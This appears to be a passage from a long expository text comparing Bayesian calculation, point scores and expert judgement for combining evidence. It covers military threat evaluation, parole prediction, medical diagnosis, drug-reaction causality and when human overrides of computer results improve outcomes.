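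Small errors in the ratios could have produced a large part of the gap. If students overstated the ratio for each of 60 items by 5% in the same direction, the errors would multiply the final odds by 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19, turning 5 to 1 into 93 to 1. About 90% of the PIP group's ratios were within 10% of even, so most items had almost no effect. The group's advantage came mainly from the roughly 2% of its ratios that exceeded 2 to 1 in either direction. Such ratios were six to ten times as common in the PIP group as in the other groups.

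Even when the truth is known, a single case does not show who used the evidence better. Edwards gives the example of a bag that is 70% red, from which five blue chips and one red happen to be drawn. Someone who then estimates a 45% probability that it is the red bag is closer to the truth than someone who says 5%. But Bayes's theorem gives 3%, so the second person has used the evidence better.

A smaller experiment by Phillips, in the same report, provides better support for PIP because the correct odds could be calculated. PIP's odds were far closer to the correct odds than the odds people estimated themselves, but were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

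### Experienced people who were too certain

Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, suspected that people looked cautious in these experiments because they were beginners with poor instructions. They complained that Kaplan and Newman had told students little about accumulating evidence except that they could turn back the pages. (The printed instructions also told students to use whatever experience they had gained.)

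In a simulation at Ohio State University, four evaluators watched an imaginary aggressor build up groups of forces and used 25 kinds of data to judge which of eight strategies each group was meant for. The evaluators had long training, with 30 four-hour sessions in the first experiment. The program generated the data from known probabilities, so every case had a correct answer, which the evaluators learned at the start of the next session. They also kept tallies of which data went with which strategy and used them to estimate the probability of each kind of data under each strategy. The computer then combined these estimates.

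The data themselves were uncertain. An intelligence officer might be 70% sure that a group had two air squadrons and 30% sure that it had some other number. The computer used Dodson's modification of Bayes's theorem, which calculates the posterior probability under each possibility and then averages the results, weighted by how likely each possibility is. For example, an operator might be 80% sure that an aircraft is flying low. If a low aircraft is 60% likely to be hostile and a high one 40%, the probability that this aircraft is hostile is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%.

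For roughly the first half of the experiment, the computer assigned a higher probability to the correct strategy than the evaluators did. After that, the probabilities were about equal. Schum and colleagues also counted how often the strategy rated most probable was the correct one.

| | Computer's first choice correct | Evaluators' first choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (716 judgements) | 387 (54%) | 339 (47%) |
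| Second experiment (720 judgements) | 400 (56%) | 406 (56%) |

The computer's lead in the first experiment was statistically significant. Some evaluators never learned to use all the evidence. After 28 sessions, two of them were still ignoring at least eight of the 25 kinds of data.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the sensor records progressively worse, which should have favoured the computer. The computer made more correct first choices than the evaluators with the worst records (136 to 121), but the evaluators made more with better records, and this pattern could have been due to chance. Overall, the evaluators assigned significantly more probability to the true strategies than the computer did, but they did not choose the right strategy significantly more often. The researchers concluded that the evaluators had been more certain than the data justified.

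The scoring encouraged evaluators to put 100% on a single strategy. Suppose an evaluator is 60% sure of one strategy and 40% sure of a second. If those probabilities are accurate, reporting them honestly earns an average score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while writing 100% for the first strategy earns 0.60. Writing 100% also takes less work than filling in eight numbers, and there was no penalty for being confidently wrong. People therefore aren't naturally cautious in every task. Their errors depend on experience, incentives and the way they have to answer, and a correction for excessive caution would have made these evaluators' estimates worse.

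The laboratory work left it unclear whether these methods improve real decisions. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978) reviewed the field for the US defence research agency in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*. They judged the evidence strong that formulas combine information better than people do, but conceded that nobody could say whether decision aids had improved actual decisions, or by how much. This is hard to test because important decisions are often unique and busy commanders seldom want to take part in a controlled experiment.

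### Counting the same evidence twice

The most common way to get a wrong answer from correct likelihood ratios is to multiply them when the cues aren't independent. If the prior odds are even and ten messages repeat one report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the nine copies add no evidence, and the probability of "hostile" should stay at 60%. A program that multiplies all ten ratios gets odds of 58 to 1, or 98%.

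Some correlation is harmless. Edwards imagines that Russia cancels all army leave and recalls its diplomats from Washington. These events tend to happen together because both are signs of a coming war. If they are unrelated once it is known whether war is coming, the computer can safely multiply their ratios. Multiplying is unsafe when the data are linked in a way the hypotheses don't account for, as when two reports come from one informant.

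Two cues can also be worth more together than apart. In Edwards's murder example, one cue is that the suspect is left-handed and the other is that the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Neither is strong evidence alone, but together they are, because left-handed people find such a blow easier. The correct ratio for two cues is

[P(first | H) / P(first | F)] × [P(second | H, first) / P(second | F, first)],

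where H and F are the two hypotheses. The second fraction is the ratio of the second cue among cases that already show the first. For an exact copy it is 1. In the murder case it is larger than the second cue's ratio on its own.

Edwards expected that designers could often ignore such links in data from technical sensors. Hauge and colleagues found shared failures among pressure and temperature transmitters, which suggests that Edwards was too optimistic. It is safer to treat readings from one instrument as a single cue with one ratio.

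### Missing hypotheses and wrong starting odds

A computer can only divide the probability among the hypotheses on its list. Take the friendly pilot whose damaged aircraft looks hostile. Suppose 2% of approaching aircraft are damaged friends that always show all four of the computer's hostile signs, 48% are ordinary friends and 50% are hostile. When all four signs appear, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is

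(0.50 × 0.1296) / (0.50 × 0.1296 + 0.48 × 0.0256 + 0.02 × 1) = 67%.

A program without the third hypothesis reports 83.5%, and nothing in its output shows that anything is wrong.

Edwards recommended including "some other explanation" among the hypotheses, but it is hard to judge how probable evidence would be under an explanation nobody has specified. In his war simulation the catch-all was "some other major conflict", and students needed a good deal of instruction before they could judge ratios for it. Edwards relied partly on people to notice when none of the listed hypotheses fitted the facts, and he left inventing new ones entirely to them.

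Prior odds can be wrong too. Edwards thought this hardly mattered in a military warning system, because a large amount of data would soon outweigh any starting probability that wasn't close to 0 or 1. That is reasonable for hundreds of informative items, but not for five weak cues. If only one aircraft in ten is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and an aircraft for which all five cues point to "hostile" is hostile 64% of the time. A program still set to a prior of one half calculates 94%, which is above the 90% threshold, so the battery would fire when it should hold.

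The simple calculation also assumes that the truth doesn't change while evidence accumulates. If a government decides on war on Thursday, the computer still counts the peaceful signs from the previous three days as evidence of peace. To avoid this, a designer has to give old evidence less weight or model the possibility of a change.

### Combining a person's confidence with a classifier's

Edwards asked experts to judge likelihood ratios because most military crises have no record of similar cases. Where records exist, he preferred to calculate the ratios from counts. A designer with such records can treat a person's answer, including the stated confidence, as another cue and measure its likelihood ratio. Suppose an operator says "hostile, high confidence" for 40% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, whatever the operator means by "high".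 The same answer from an overconfident operator would have a lower measured ratio than it would from a well-calibrated one.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a model that combines labels from people and image classifiers, which are programs trained to name what a picture shows. Both labelled the same distorted photographs. The people also rated their confidence, and the classifiers produced a score for each possible label. The model estimated how reliable each source was and how strongly their confidence was correlated, then combined their results. A person and a classifier could do better together than two people or two classifiers, even if one of the pair was less accurate. The gap in accuracy could be larger when the correlation was lower, because a less accurate source adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the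 other.

In the aircraft task, a program that ignores that correlation can overestimate the probability that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose three of the computer's four cues point to "hostile" and the aircraft is on the left. The computer's odds are 2.25. An operator who considers only the side of the screen contributes a ratio of 3.17, and multiplying the two gives the correct odds of 7.1, or a probability of 87.7%. An operator who has weighed all five cues already has odds of 7.1. Multiplying these by the computer's 2.25 counts the four shared cues twice and gives a probability of 94.1%. With a threshold of 90%, the system would fire, although the operator's estimate and the correct probability are both below the threshold.

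Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, simplified the Bayesian approach by using logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probability to past cases. With two sources it can take the form

log posterior odds = a + b × (machine's log odds) + c × (person's log odds).

If the prior odds are even and the two sources are calibrated and independent, a is 0 and b and c are 1, which gives ordinary Bayesian multiplication. Fitted weights below 1 can correct for overconfidence or shared evidence. For the operator who has already weighed all five cues correctly, the fitted weight on the computer's odds would be close to 0. Yáñez and colleagues tested their method on forecasting the results of neuroscience studies, where language models were more accurate than human experts. Adding the experts' confidence-weighted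 judgements made the forecasts more accurate than those of the models alone.

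## Judgemental synthesis, and how it compares with calculation

In judgemental synthesis, a person decides which cues deserve attention, forms an idea of what is going on, and considers whether anything about the case makes the usual interpretation wrong. These steps run together. The person doesn't write down a weight for any cue, and often can't say afterwards how they reached their answer.

Forming an explanation is the part of judgemental synthesis least like adding up points. In the earlier example, a count gives the damaged friendly aircraft three hostile points. An officer who thinks of battle damage can explain all three signs with one event, and can look for confirmation, such as a distress call. But a person can also invent a plausible story that makes a hostile aircraft seem friendly.

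People's other claimed advantage over formulas is that they notice exceptions. The standard example comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Past records show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, while a table of past Fridays still gives 90%.

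### One strong cue or all of them

In *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification*, Bryant (2009) tested how people combine cues without a formula. In each of two experiments for the Canadian defence department, 48 volunteers learned to classify targets as friends or foes using four cues, which were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The targets were aircraft in the first experiment and soldiers in the second. Participants practised on 300 targets, with feedback after each one, and then classified 100 more without feedback.

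Different rules give different answers for many of the test targets. Suppose the best cue points to "friend" and the other three to "foe". Someone who relies only on the best cue answers "friend". Bayes's theorem gives "foe", because the three weaker cues have likelihood ratios of 4, 2.33 and 1.5, which multiply to 14, against 9 for the best cue. Bryant assigned each participant to the rule that best fitted the whole set of answers.

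| Condition | Best cue only | Same answers as Bayes | Equal count | Weighted sum | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, described in text | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Aircraft, shown in pictures | 23 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Soldiers, uniform the best cue | 35 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Soldiers, helmet the best cue | 5 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

People therefore have no single way of combining cues. Only 19 of the 48 participants in the aircraft experiment used the same rule for text and pictures. With the soldiers, changing which cue was most reliable reversed the result. Bryant suggests that the uniform is easy to notice, so when it was also the most reliable cue, people found it quickly and stopped looking, but when the less noticeable helmet was most reliable, they had to examine everything. He hadn't expected this effect, and his evidence that the uniform stands out came from participants' remarks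 and an informal survey of colleagues, so the explanation needs to be tested separately.

The participants whose answers matched Bayes's theorem may have relied on memory rather than calculation. Four yes-or-no cues have only 16 combinations, and after 300 examples a person could remember which ones usually meant "foe".

The participants lost accuracy in applying whichever rule they used. Over the last 50 practice targets, they averaged 80% correct with the aircraft and 75% with the soldiers. Using the best cue alone would have given 90%, and a full Bayesian calculation would have given hardly more. Most participants would have done better by finding the best cue and following it every time.

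### Experts against formulas

The oldest comparison in this field concerns parole in Illinois, where in the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, giving one point for each favourable answer. Recht (2025) retells the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

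| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count was at least as good as either psychiatrist on both measures, although they could answer "uncertain" and it had to classify everyone.

Meehl collected this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical" for any informal judgement by a specialist and "statistical" for a rule based on rates in past cases. He found that the statistical rules were seldom worse and often much better. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and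 people were clearly better in 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a similar split in their review of 48 predictions, with 52% favouring statistics, 38% showing little difference and 10% favouring clinicians.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring and university admissions. Predictions of job performance correlated .44 with later performance when a formula combined the information about candidates, and .28 when people combined it, even though some of them knew the job and the organisation well.

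When a formula predicts better than human judgement, the formula is often still poor and the judgement useless. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted which prisoners would fail, and the highest correlation was .06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and breaches of prison rules reached .22, which is still weak. However, the board had kept about 15% of the prisoners inside. If these were the ones the interviewers rated worst, the study could not test the ratings where they were most likely to be right.

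### Did both sides have the same information?

Meehl's main rule was that the person and the formula must work from the same data. Otherwise the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the evidence from how well it was used. His other rule was to test fitted formulas on new cases, unless the original sample was large enough to give stable weights.

Many later studies broke the first rule, usually by giving the person more information. The Pennsylvania interviewers met the prisoners and also had the records the formula used. Dawes and colleagues point out that the result of such an unequal comparison is clear only if the formula does better. If the person does better, they may have combined the evidence better, or they may have had information that would have improved the formula too. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which people did better with less information than the formula had.

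The exceptions they found fit this pattern. In one intensive care unit, a specialist judged patients' prospects better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version of the system was better than such judgements at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, most clearly separates gathering information from combining it. Pathologists rated nine features of each biopsy slide and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists had seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The formula still depended on their ratings of the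 features.

### Why formulas win on average

Part of the answer is that a formula gives identical cases the same result, while a person may not. Researchers can split a person's judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the cues would reproduce, a steady part that it would not, and random variation. According to Dawes and colleagues, studies consistently find that only the first part is related to the truth, even though a feeling for unusual combinations of cues should show up in the second.

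Recht adds a mathematical argument. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let q be the fraction of the group for whom the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p, and the penalty is the squared distance between p and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. The group's average penalty is

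q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast for everyone in the group is the group's rate. Other scoring rules may have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on q and the rule.

Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record violate parole. Forecasting 30% for all of them gives a penalty of 0.21. An interviewer who meets them forecasts 10% for half and 50% for the other half. If the interviewer's impressions are unrelated to what happens later, the penalty rises to 0.25. If 10% of the first half and 50% of the second do violate parole, it falls to 0.17. The interviewer may feel equally sure in both situations, and the only way to distinguish them is to check a count of past forecasts against outcomes. Meehl applied the same test to the broken-leg example. He accepted that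 a clinician might spot exceptions, but asked how often clinicians were right when they said they had found one.

At the University of Oregon, Dawes tried this on applications for graduate study in psychology. He told the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above a cut-off on grades and test scores, but he secretly included any below it who had some special strength. The committee rated none of these highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one, another applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength and better scores.

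Recht's proof does not fully support his conclusion that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". The proof identifies the best forecast once all the outcomes are known, but a working formula has to estimate q from earlier cases, and can estimate it badly if those cases are few or conditions have changed. The proof also does not rule out that a person could forecast q. The evidence that people's forecasts are usually further from q than those of formulas is empirical.

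### Where Meehl's result stops

More usefully, Recht lists the conditions under which the comparison makes sense. There must be few enough possible outcomes to count how often each occurs, the data must be machine-readable, and the scoring must be by averages over many cases.

"Is this aircraft hostile?" meets the first condition. "What is this aircraft trying to do?" fails it because the question is open, and Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for such questions. The second condition rules out fewer cases than it did in 1954 because programs can now read doctors' notes, not only test scores, but someone often still has to observe the patient and record what they see.

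Scoring by averages is the condition people have resisted most. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so, because he certainly will or certainly won't. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill replied to a similar objection from doctors in 1952. He argued that if every patient is unique, doctors have no more reason than statisticians to learn from earlier patients. Hill's argument supports predicting from past cases, but it doesn't settle what a decision should aim for. Recht argues that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the scoring leaves out, and that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

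He also warns about formulas that nobody maintains. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, while a medical risk score may stay in use for decades even though it loses accuracy within years.

### Diagnosis, where doctors often hold their own

Doctors do much better in a review limited to medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and pneumonia. In each study, doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients, and later tests or follow-up showed who had the disease. The review counted missed diagnoses separately from false alarms.

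In 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%), the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases among the patients they cleared. The rule missed a smaller proportion in two and a larger proportion in eight. Five of the 46 involved doctors who had seen the rule's result. In seven of the other 41, the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other. The same was true of the doctors in 14. There was no clear difference in 16, and in the remaining four the rule was better on one measure and the doctors on the other.

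Four of the studies show how different the results could be.

| Condition | Method | Patients with the disease whom it caught | Patients without it whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung (8,138 patients) | Doctors | 71% | 69% |
| | PERC rule | 96% | 25% |
| Clot in the lung (1,038 patients) | Doctors | 90% | 58% |
| | Revised Geneva score | 89% | 33% |
| Bacteria in the blood (257 patients) | Doctors | 53% | 84% |
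| | Leibovici rule | 97% | 60% |
| Head injury in children (1,065 patients) | Doctors | 95% | 86% |
| | CHALICE criteria | 89% | 57% |

Sanders and colleagues attribute most differences between the doctors and the rules to thresholds. The PERC rule clears a patient only if every warning sign is absent, so it misses few clots but sends many healthy people for tests. Whether that is better than the doctors' performance depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan. But different thresholds cannot explain the Geneva and CHALICE results, in which the doctors caught at least as many cases as the rules and raised far fewer false alarms.

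These results are hard to compare with Meehl's for several reasons. The doctors had examined the patients, whereas each rule used only its own short list of findings. Some rules, such as the Wells score for clots in the lung, also depend partly on the doctor's judgement. Many studies had doctors fill in a standard form, which may have made them more careful than usual. However, the researchers who worked out a rule's result may often have already known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts.

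Studies of ankle injuries show how much a study's design can affect the comparison. In two of three studies, doctors using their own judgement appeared to need fewer X-rays than if they had followed the Ottawa ankle rules. But these doctors probably knew that an X-ray would follow or was available anyway, so saying "no fracture" carried little risk. In a French randomised trial where the doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they decided for themselves and 79% when they applied the rules.

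### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements for trusting an intuition. The situation must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those regularities from quick, clear feedback. They warned that feeling confident is a poor guide to whether either requirement is met.

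Parole meets neither condition. Much of what leads a released prisoner to offend again happens after the interview, such as meeting certain old friends in his first days out, and the interviewer may never hear how the case ended. An emergency doctor often learns within hours whether a scan found a clot. This difference may help explain why doctors did better in the diagnostic studies, although none of those studies tested it.

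Feedback alone doesn't guarantee skill. Bryant's participants had regular cues and were given the answer immediately after every practice target, but they still did worse than they would have by using just one cue. However, three hundred targets is little practice, and the evaluators in Schum and colleagues' simulated war matched the computer only after far longer training.

### Structure without a formula

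If people combine evidence badly, an organisation can give them a procedure while leaving the judgement to them. Intelligence agencies promote one called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rates how credible and relevant each piece is, and marks how consistent it is with each hypothesis. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent marks and treats the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely.

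Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested this on 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel. In six imaginary cases, each participant judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants of varying reliability. One group used Heuer's method and the other judged without it.

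The cases had no true answers, so the experiment measured coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements fitted together. Beforehand, each participant had put a number on every phrase and reliability grade. From these numbers the researchers could calculate what the participant ought to conclude. For instance, someone might take "likely" to mean 75%, a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95%. If the background check and the weak informant point to "street artist" and the strong informant to "gang member", the odds of "gang member" are

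(0.25/0.75) × (0.45/0.55) × (0.95/0.05) = 5.2,

or a probability of 84%.

Heuer's method gave no advantage on any of the measures that Karvetski and Mandel compared. In both groups, the probabilities for "gang member" and "street artist" added up to well over 100%. Both groups also stayed much too close to even odds, the same caution that Edwards had found with poker chips. When two cases were mirror images, the answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points with the method and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

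The method may have failed because it doesn't say whether "consistent" means that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. Participants also gave evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss about a third as much weight, on average, as evidence they considered certain. Scoring only the inconsistencies also discards information. If a report is 90% probable under one hypothesis and 30% under the other, its likelihood ratio is 3, but an analyst could fairly call it consistent with both, and it would then change neither score.

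The participants were not analysts, and coherent judgements can still be wrong. An earlier experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) used intelligence analysts and a task with correct answers. Analysts who followed Heuer's method made judgements that were less coherent and marginally less accurate than those of the other analysts. Neither result counts against structured methods in general, since a point score is also one. Both results do show that an organisation should test a procedure before requiring it.

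### Did the drug cause the reaction?

Drug safety specialists and their colleagues use all three procedures to answer the same question. When a patient develops a rash after taking a new medicine, for example, someone has to decide whether the medicine caused it. Specialists can read the case and give an opinion, a nurse or pharmacist can fill in a point score, or an analyst can calculate a probability.

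The best-known point score, from *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo and colleagues, 1981), has ten questions. A case gets two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, one if it improved when the patient stopped, two if it came back when the patient took the drug again, and two if nothing else could have caused it. Some answers subtract points. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

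Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists assess 63 suspected reactions, first by judgement and later with the score. Any two of them put 38% to 63% of the cases in the same category using judgement, and 83% to 92% using the score. They were much more consistent with the score, but this doesn't show that their answers were right. Usually no test can settle whether a drug caused a particular rash, so specialists get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein required, and researchers have no sure standard for checking any of the methods.

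A Bayesian assessment starts with how common the reaction is with and without the drug. Suppose 5% of patients on one drug get a rash, compared with 1% of similar patients not taking it. Four out of five rashes in patients on the drug are then due to it, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. If the timing, the recovery and the lack of another explanation are together three times as probable if the drug caused the rash, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If 1.1% of patients on another drug get a rash, against the same 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 10, and the same evidence raises the probability to only 23%.

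Naranjo's score can be the same for both patients. If each drug has earlier reports of a rash, which earns one point, both cases total 6 and count as "probable". Despite its title, the score doesn't produce a probability, and it doesn't account for how often the reaction happens without the drug.

The score needs only a few minutes and the patient's notes. A panel of specialists takes much longer, but can assess a reaction that nobody has described before. The Bayesian method needs rates for the particular drug and reaction, as well as likelihood ratios for the timing and the recovery. For an old and widely used drug, an analyst may find these figures in published studies. For a new drug, they may not exist. Specialists then have to estimate them, and any errors in their judgement carry over into the calculation.

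## The step at which a person accepts or rejects the result

Formulas usually combine evidence better than people do, but people sometimes know things that the formula leaves out. One compromise is to have a computer apply the formula and let a person override the result. Only the answers the person changes affect whether this works better than the computer alone, because the rest stay the same.

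### The override arithmetic

Suppose a computer sorts 1,000 cases into two classes and gets 900 right, and a reviewer overrides 80 of its answers. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If 50 overrides are corrections and 30 are new errors, the number of right answers rises to 920, but if those figures are reversed, it falls to 880. When both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

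The computer is wrong in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so a reviewer who overrode 80 answers at random would correct about 8 errors and introduce about 72. To break even, a reviewer must be nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The successful reviewer overrode 50% of the wrong answers and 3.3% of the right ones, a ratio of 15. The unsuccessful reviewer overrode 30% of the wrong answers and 5.6% of the right ones, a ratio of 5.4, and so introduced more errors than they corrected, despite being better than chance at spotting errors.

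In general, if the computer is right with probability a, the ratio has to exceed a / (1 − a). This is 9 for a computer that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre program may therefore worsen those of a more accurate one, even with the same skill.

With unequal costs, the two directions of override need separate standards. As before, let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An override that cancels an attack saves F if the aircraft is friendly and costs M if it is hostile. If a share s of these overrides is right, they reduce the total cost when

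s × F > (1 − s) × M, or s > M / (F + M).

If shooting down a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy through, cancelling attacks that the computer recommends reduces total harm when more than 10% of the cancellations are right. Ordering attacks that it advises against reduces harm only when more than 90% of those orders are right. An officer who cancels 20 attacks and is right about five makes ten more errors than the computer would have, but prevents 45 units of harm and adds only 15. An organisation that scored its officers on accuracy would penalise this one for decisions that reduced harm overall.

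### A new fact or a second opinion

A reviewer can disagree with the computed result because they have information that the calculation left out, or because they would weigh the same data differently. Reweighing the data helps only if the calculation is wrong, for instance because its prior odds are out of date.

A new fact justifies an override only if it outweighs the computer's evidence, which means that its likelihood ratio must be larger than the odds in favour of the computer's answer. In the air defence simulation, the operator's extra cue, the side of the screen, has a likelihood ratio of 3.17. If three of the computer's four cues point to "friendly", the odds in favour of "friendly" are 2.25, so an operator who sees the aircraft on the left should override. Such overrides are right 58.5% of the time. If all four cues point to "friendly", the odds are 5.06 and the operator should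 accept the computer's answer, because an override would be right only 38.5% of the time.

The same test applies to Meehl's professor with the broken leg. Going by past Fridays, the odds that he goes to the cinema are 9 to 1. A broken leg easily outweighs those odds, but a slight cold does not. Dawes, Faust and Meehl objected in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

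A few imagined exceptions are enough to cancel the benefit of catching the real ones. Suppose a professor is forecast to go to the cinema on each of 1,000 Fridays. On five of them he has a broken leg, and the reviewer notices and overrides the forecast every time. The reviewer also overrides 20 forecasts for reasons that don't matter, such as the professor looking tired. He goes to the cinema on 18 of those 20 Fridays, as usual, so the reviewer has corrected seven forecasts, two of them by luck, and added 18 errors. At this rate, a reviewer who catches all five broken legs improves the forecasts overall only if they make no more than about six false exceptions.

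### A commander with a Bayesian computer

In *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid* (1964), Southard, Schum and Briggs of Ohio State University tested whether a computed probability would help the person in charge. An eight-man team evaluated the threat from an imaginary aggressor, using reports from simulated reconnaissance flights. The team's commanding officer estimated the probability of each strategy the aggressor might be following. In half the trials, he could see the computer's Bayesian probabilities first. His estimates were somewhat better with the aid, and the improvement grew as the team had more data to process, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

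Schum and colleagues report that the computer's probabilities were significantly better than the commander's own. He gained little from having them, although an experiment with a single team could easily miss a modest benefit.

The second experiment, *Subject Control Over a Bayesian Hypothesis-Selection Aid in a Complex Information-Processing System* (1964), tested whether a commander with more control over the aid would accept it more readily and judge better. Schum and colleagues report that the amount of control made no difference to his performance. His estimates were almost exactly as accurate as the computer's from the same data, and slightly better towards the end of the 240 trials. They went from cautious to very high over the trials. The result is weak evidence against adjustable aids, because an aid that worked from the same data could add little to the judgment of a commander this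 good, however much control he had over it.

### Adjustable likelihood ratios

Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1982), in *An Iterative Bayesian Decision Aid*, gave military intelligence analysts control over every number in the calculation. Their technical report, *Improving Tactical Intelligence Analysis* (1981), explains that they did this because discussions and early trials had made clear that analysts would never use an aid whose probabilities they could not revise.

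The analyst first gave the starting odds for each course of action open to the enemy, and judged the likelihood ratios for each message as it came in. The computer worked out the new probabilities, which the analyst could accept or change. If the analyst changed a probability, the computer calculated the likelihood ratio that would have produced it and displayed this next to the original one. For example, starting odds of 2 to 1 and a ratio of 3 give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. An analyst who finds this too high might enter 75%, which is 3 to 1. The computer would then display a ratio of 1.5 next to the original 3. The analyst must decide whether the message was that weak, and can keep revising the ratio and the probability until they agree.

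In the exercise, 30 analysts, 12 experienced and 18 just out of training, received ten messages and judged which of four routes an enemy would use to attack. The 15 who had the aid separated the likely routes from the unlikely ones much more sharply than the 15 who didn't, and their final odds were closer to the odds that Bayes's theorem gave from their own ratios. Experience made no significant difference.

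Nobody could tell whether the aid made the analysts more accurate, because the exercise had no correct answer. The routes called "likely" were those that most of the analysts favoured. The comparison among the experienced analysts was also uneven, because the five without the aid gave odds only at the beginning and end and did not rate each message.

When analysts are free to adjust computed results, those who cut back every one restore the caution that the calculation removes. Edwards had already seen this problem when students who could see the running total trimmed their ratios. Adelman and colleagues found that analysts differed widely, with some keeping close to Bayes's theorem and others being slightly or extremely conservative. But analysts might not have used an aid that didn't let them adjust its results.

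### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or following the computer too readily, can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the computer gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though the alternative is worse.

*Believing or doubting*, Barot's 2024 review for the French data protection authority, describes experiments in which people trusted a program too little or too much. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when those had up to twice the algorithm's error rate. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), clinicians chose treatments for imaginary psychiatric patients. Those who saw a program's recommendations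 did about as well overall as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the program. When the program was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who had no advice.

Whether the advice comes from a machine may not matter much. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice written by people, but labelled some of it as from an AI system. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried that label, yet bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Barot suggests that people may follow advice because they have not yet formed their own opinion, rather than because they especially defer to computers.

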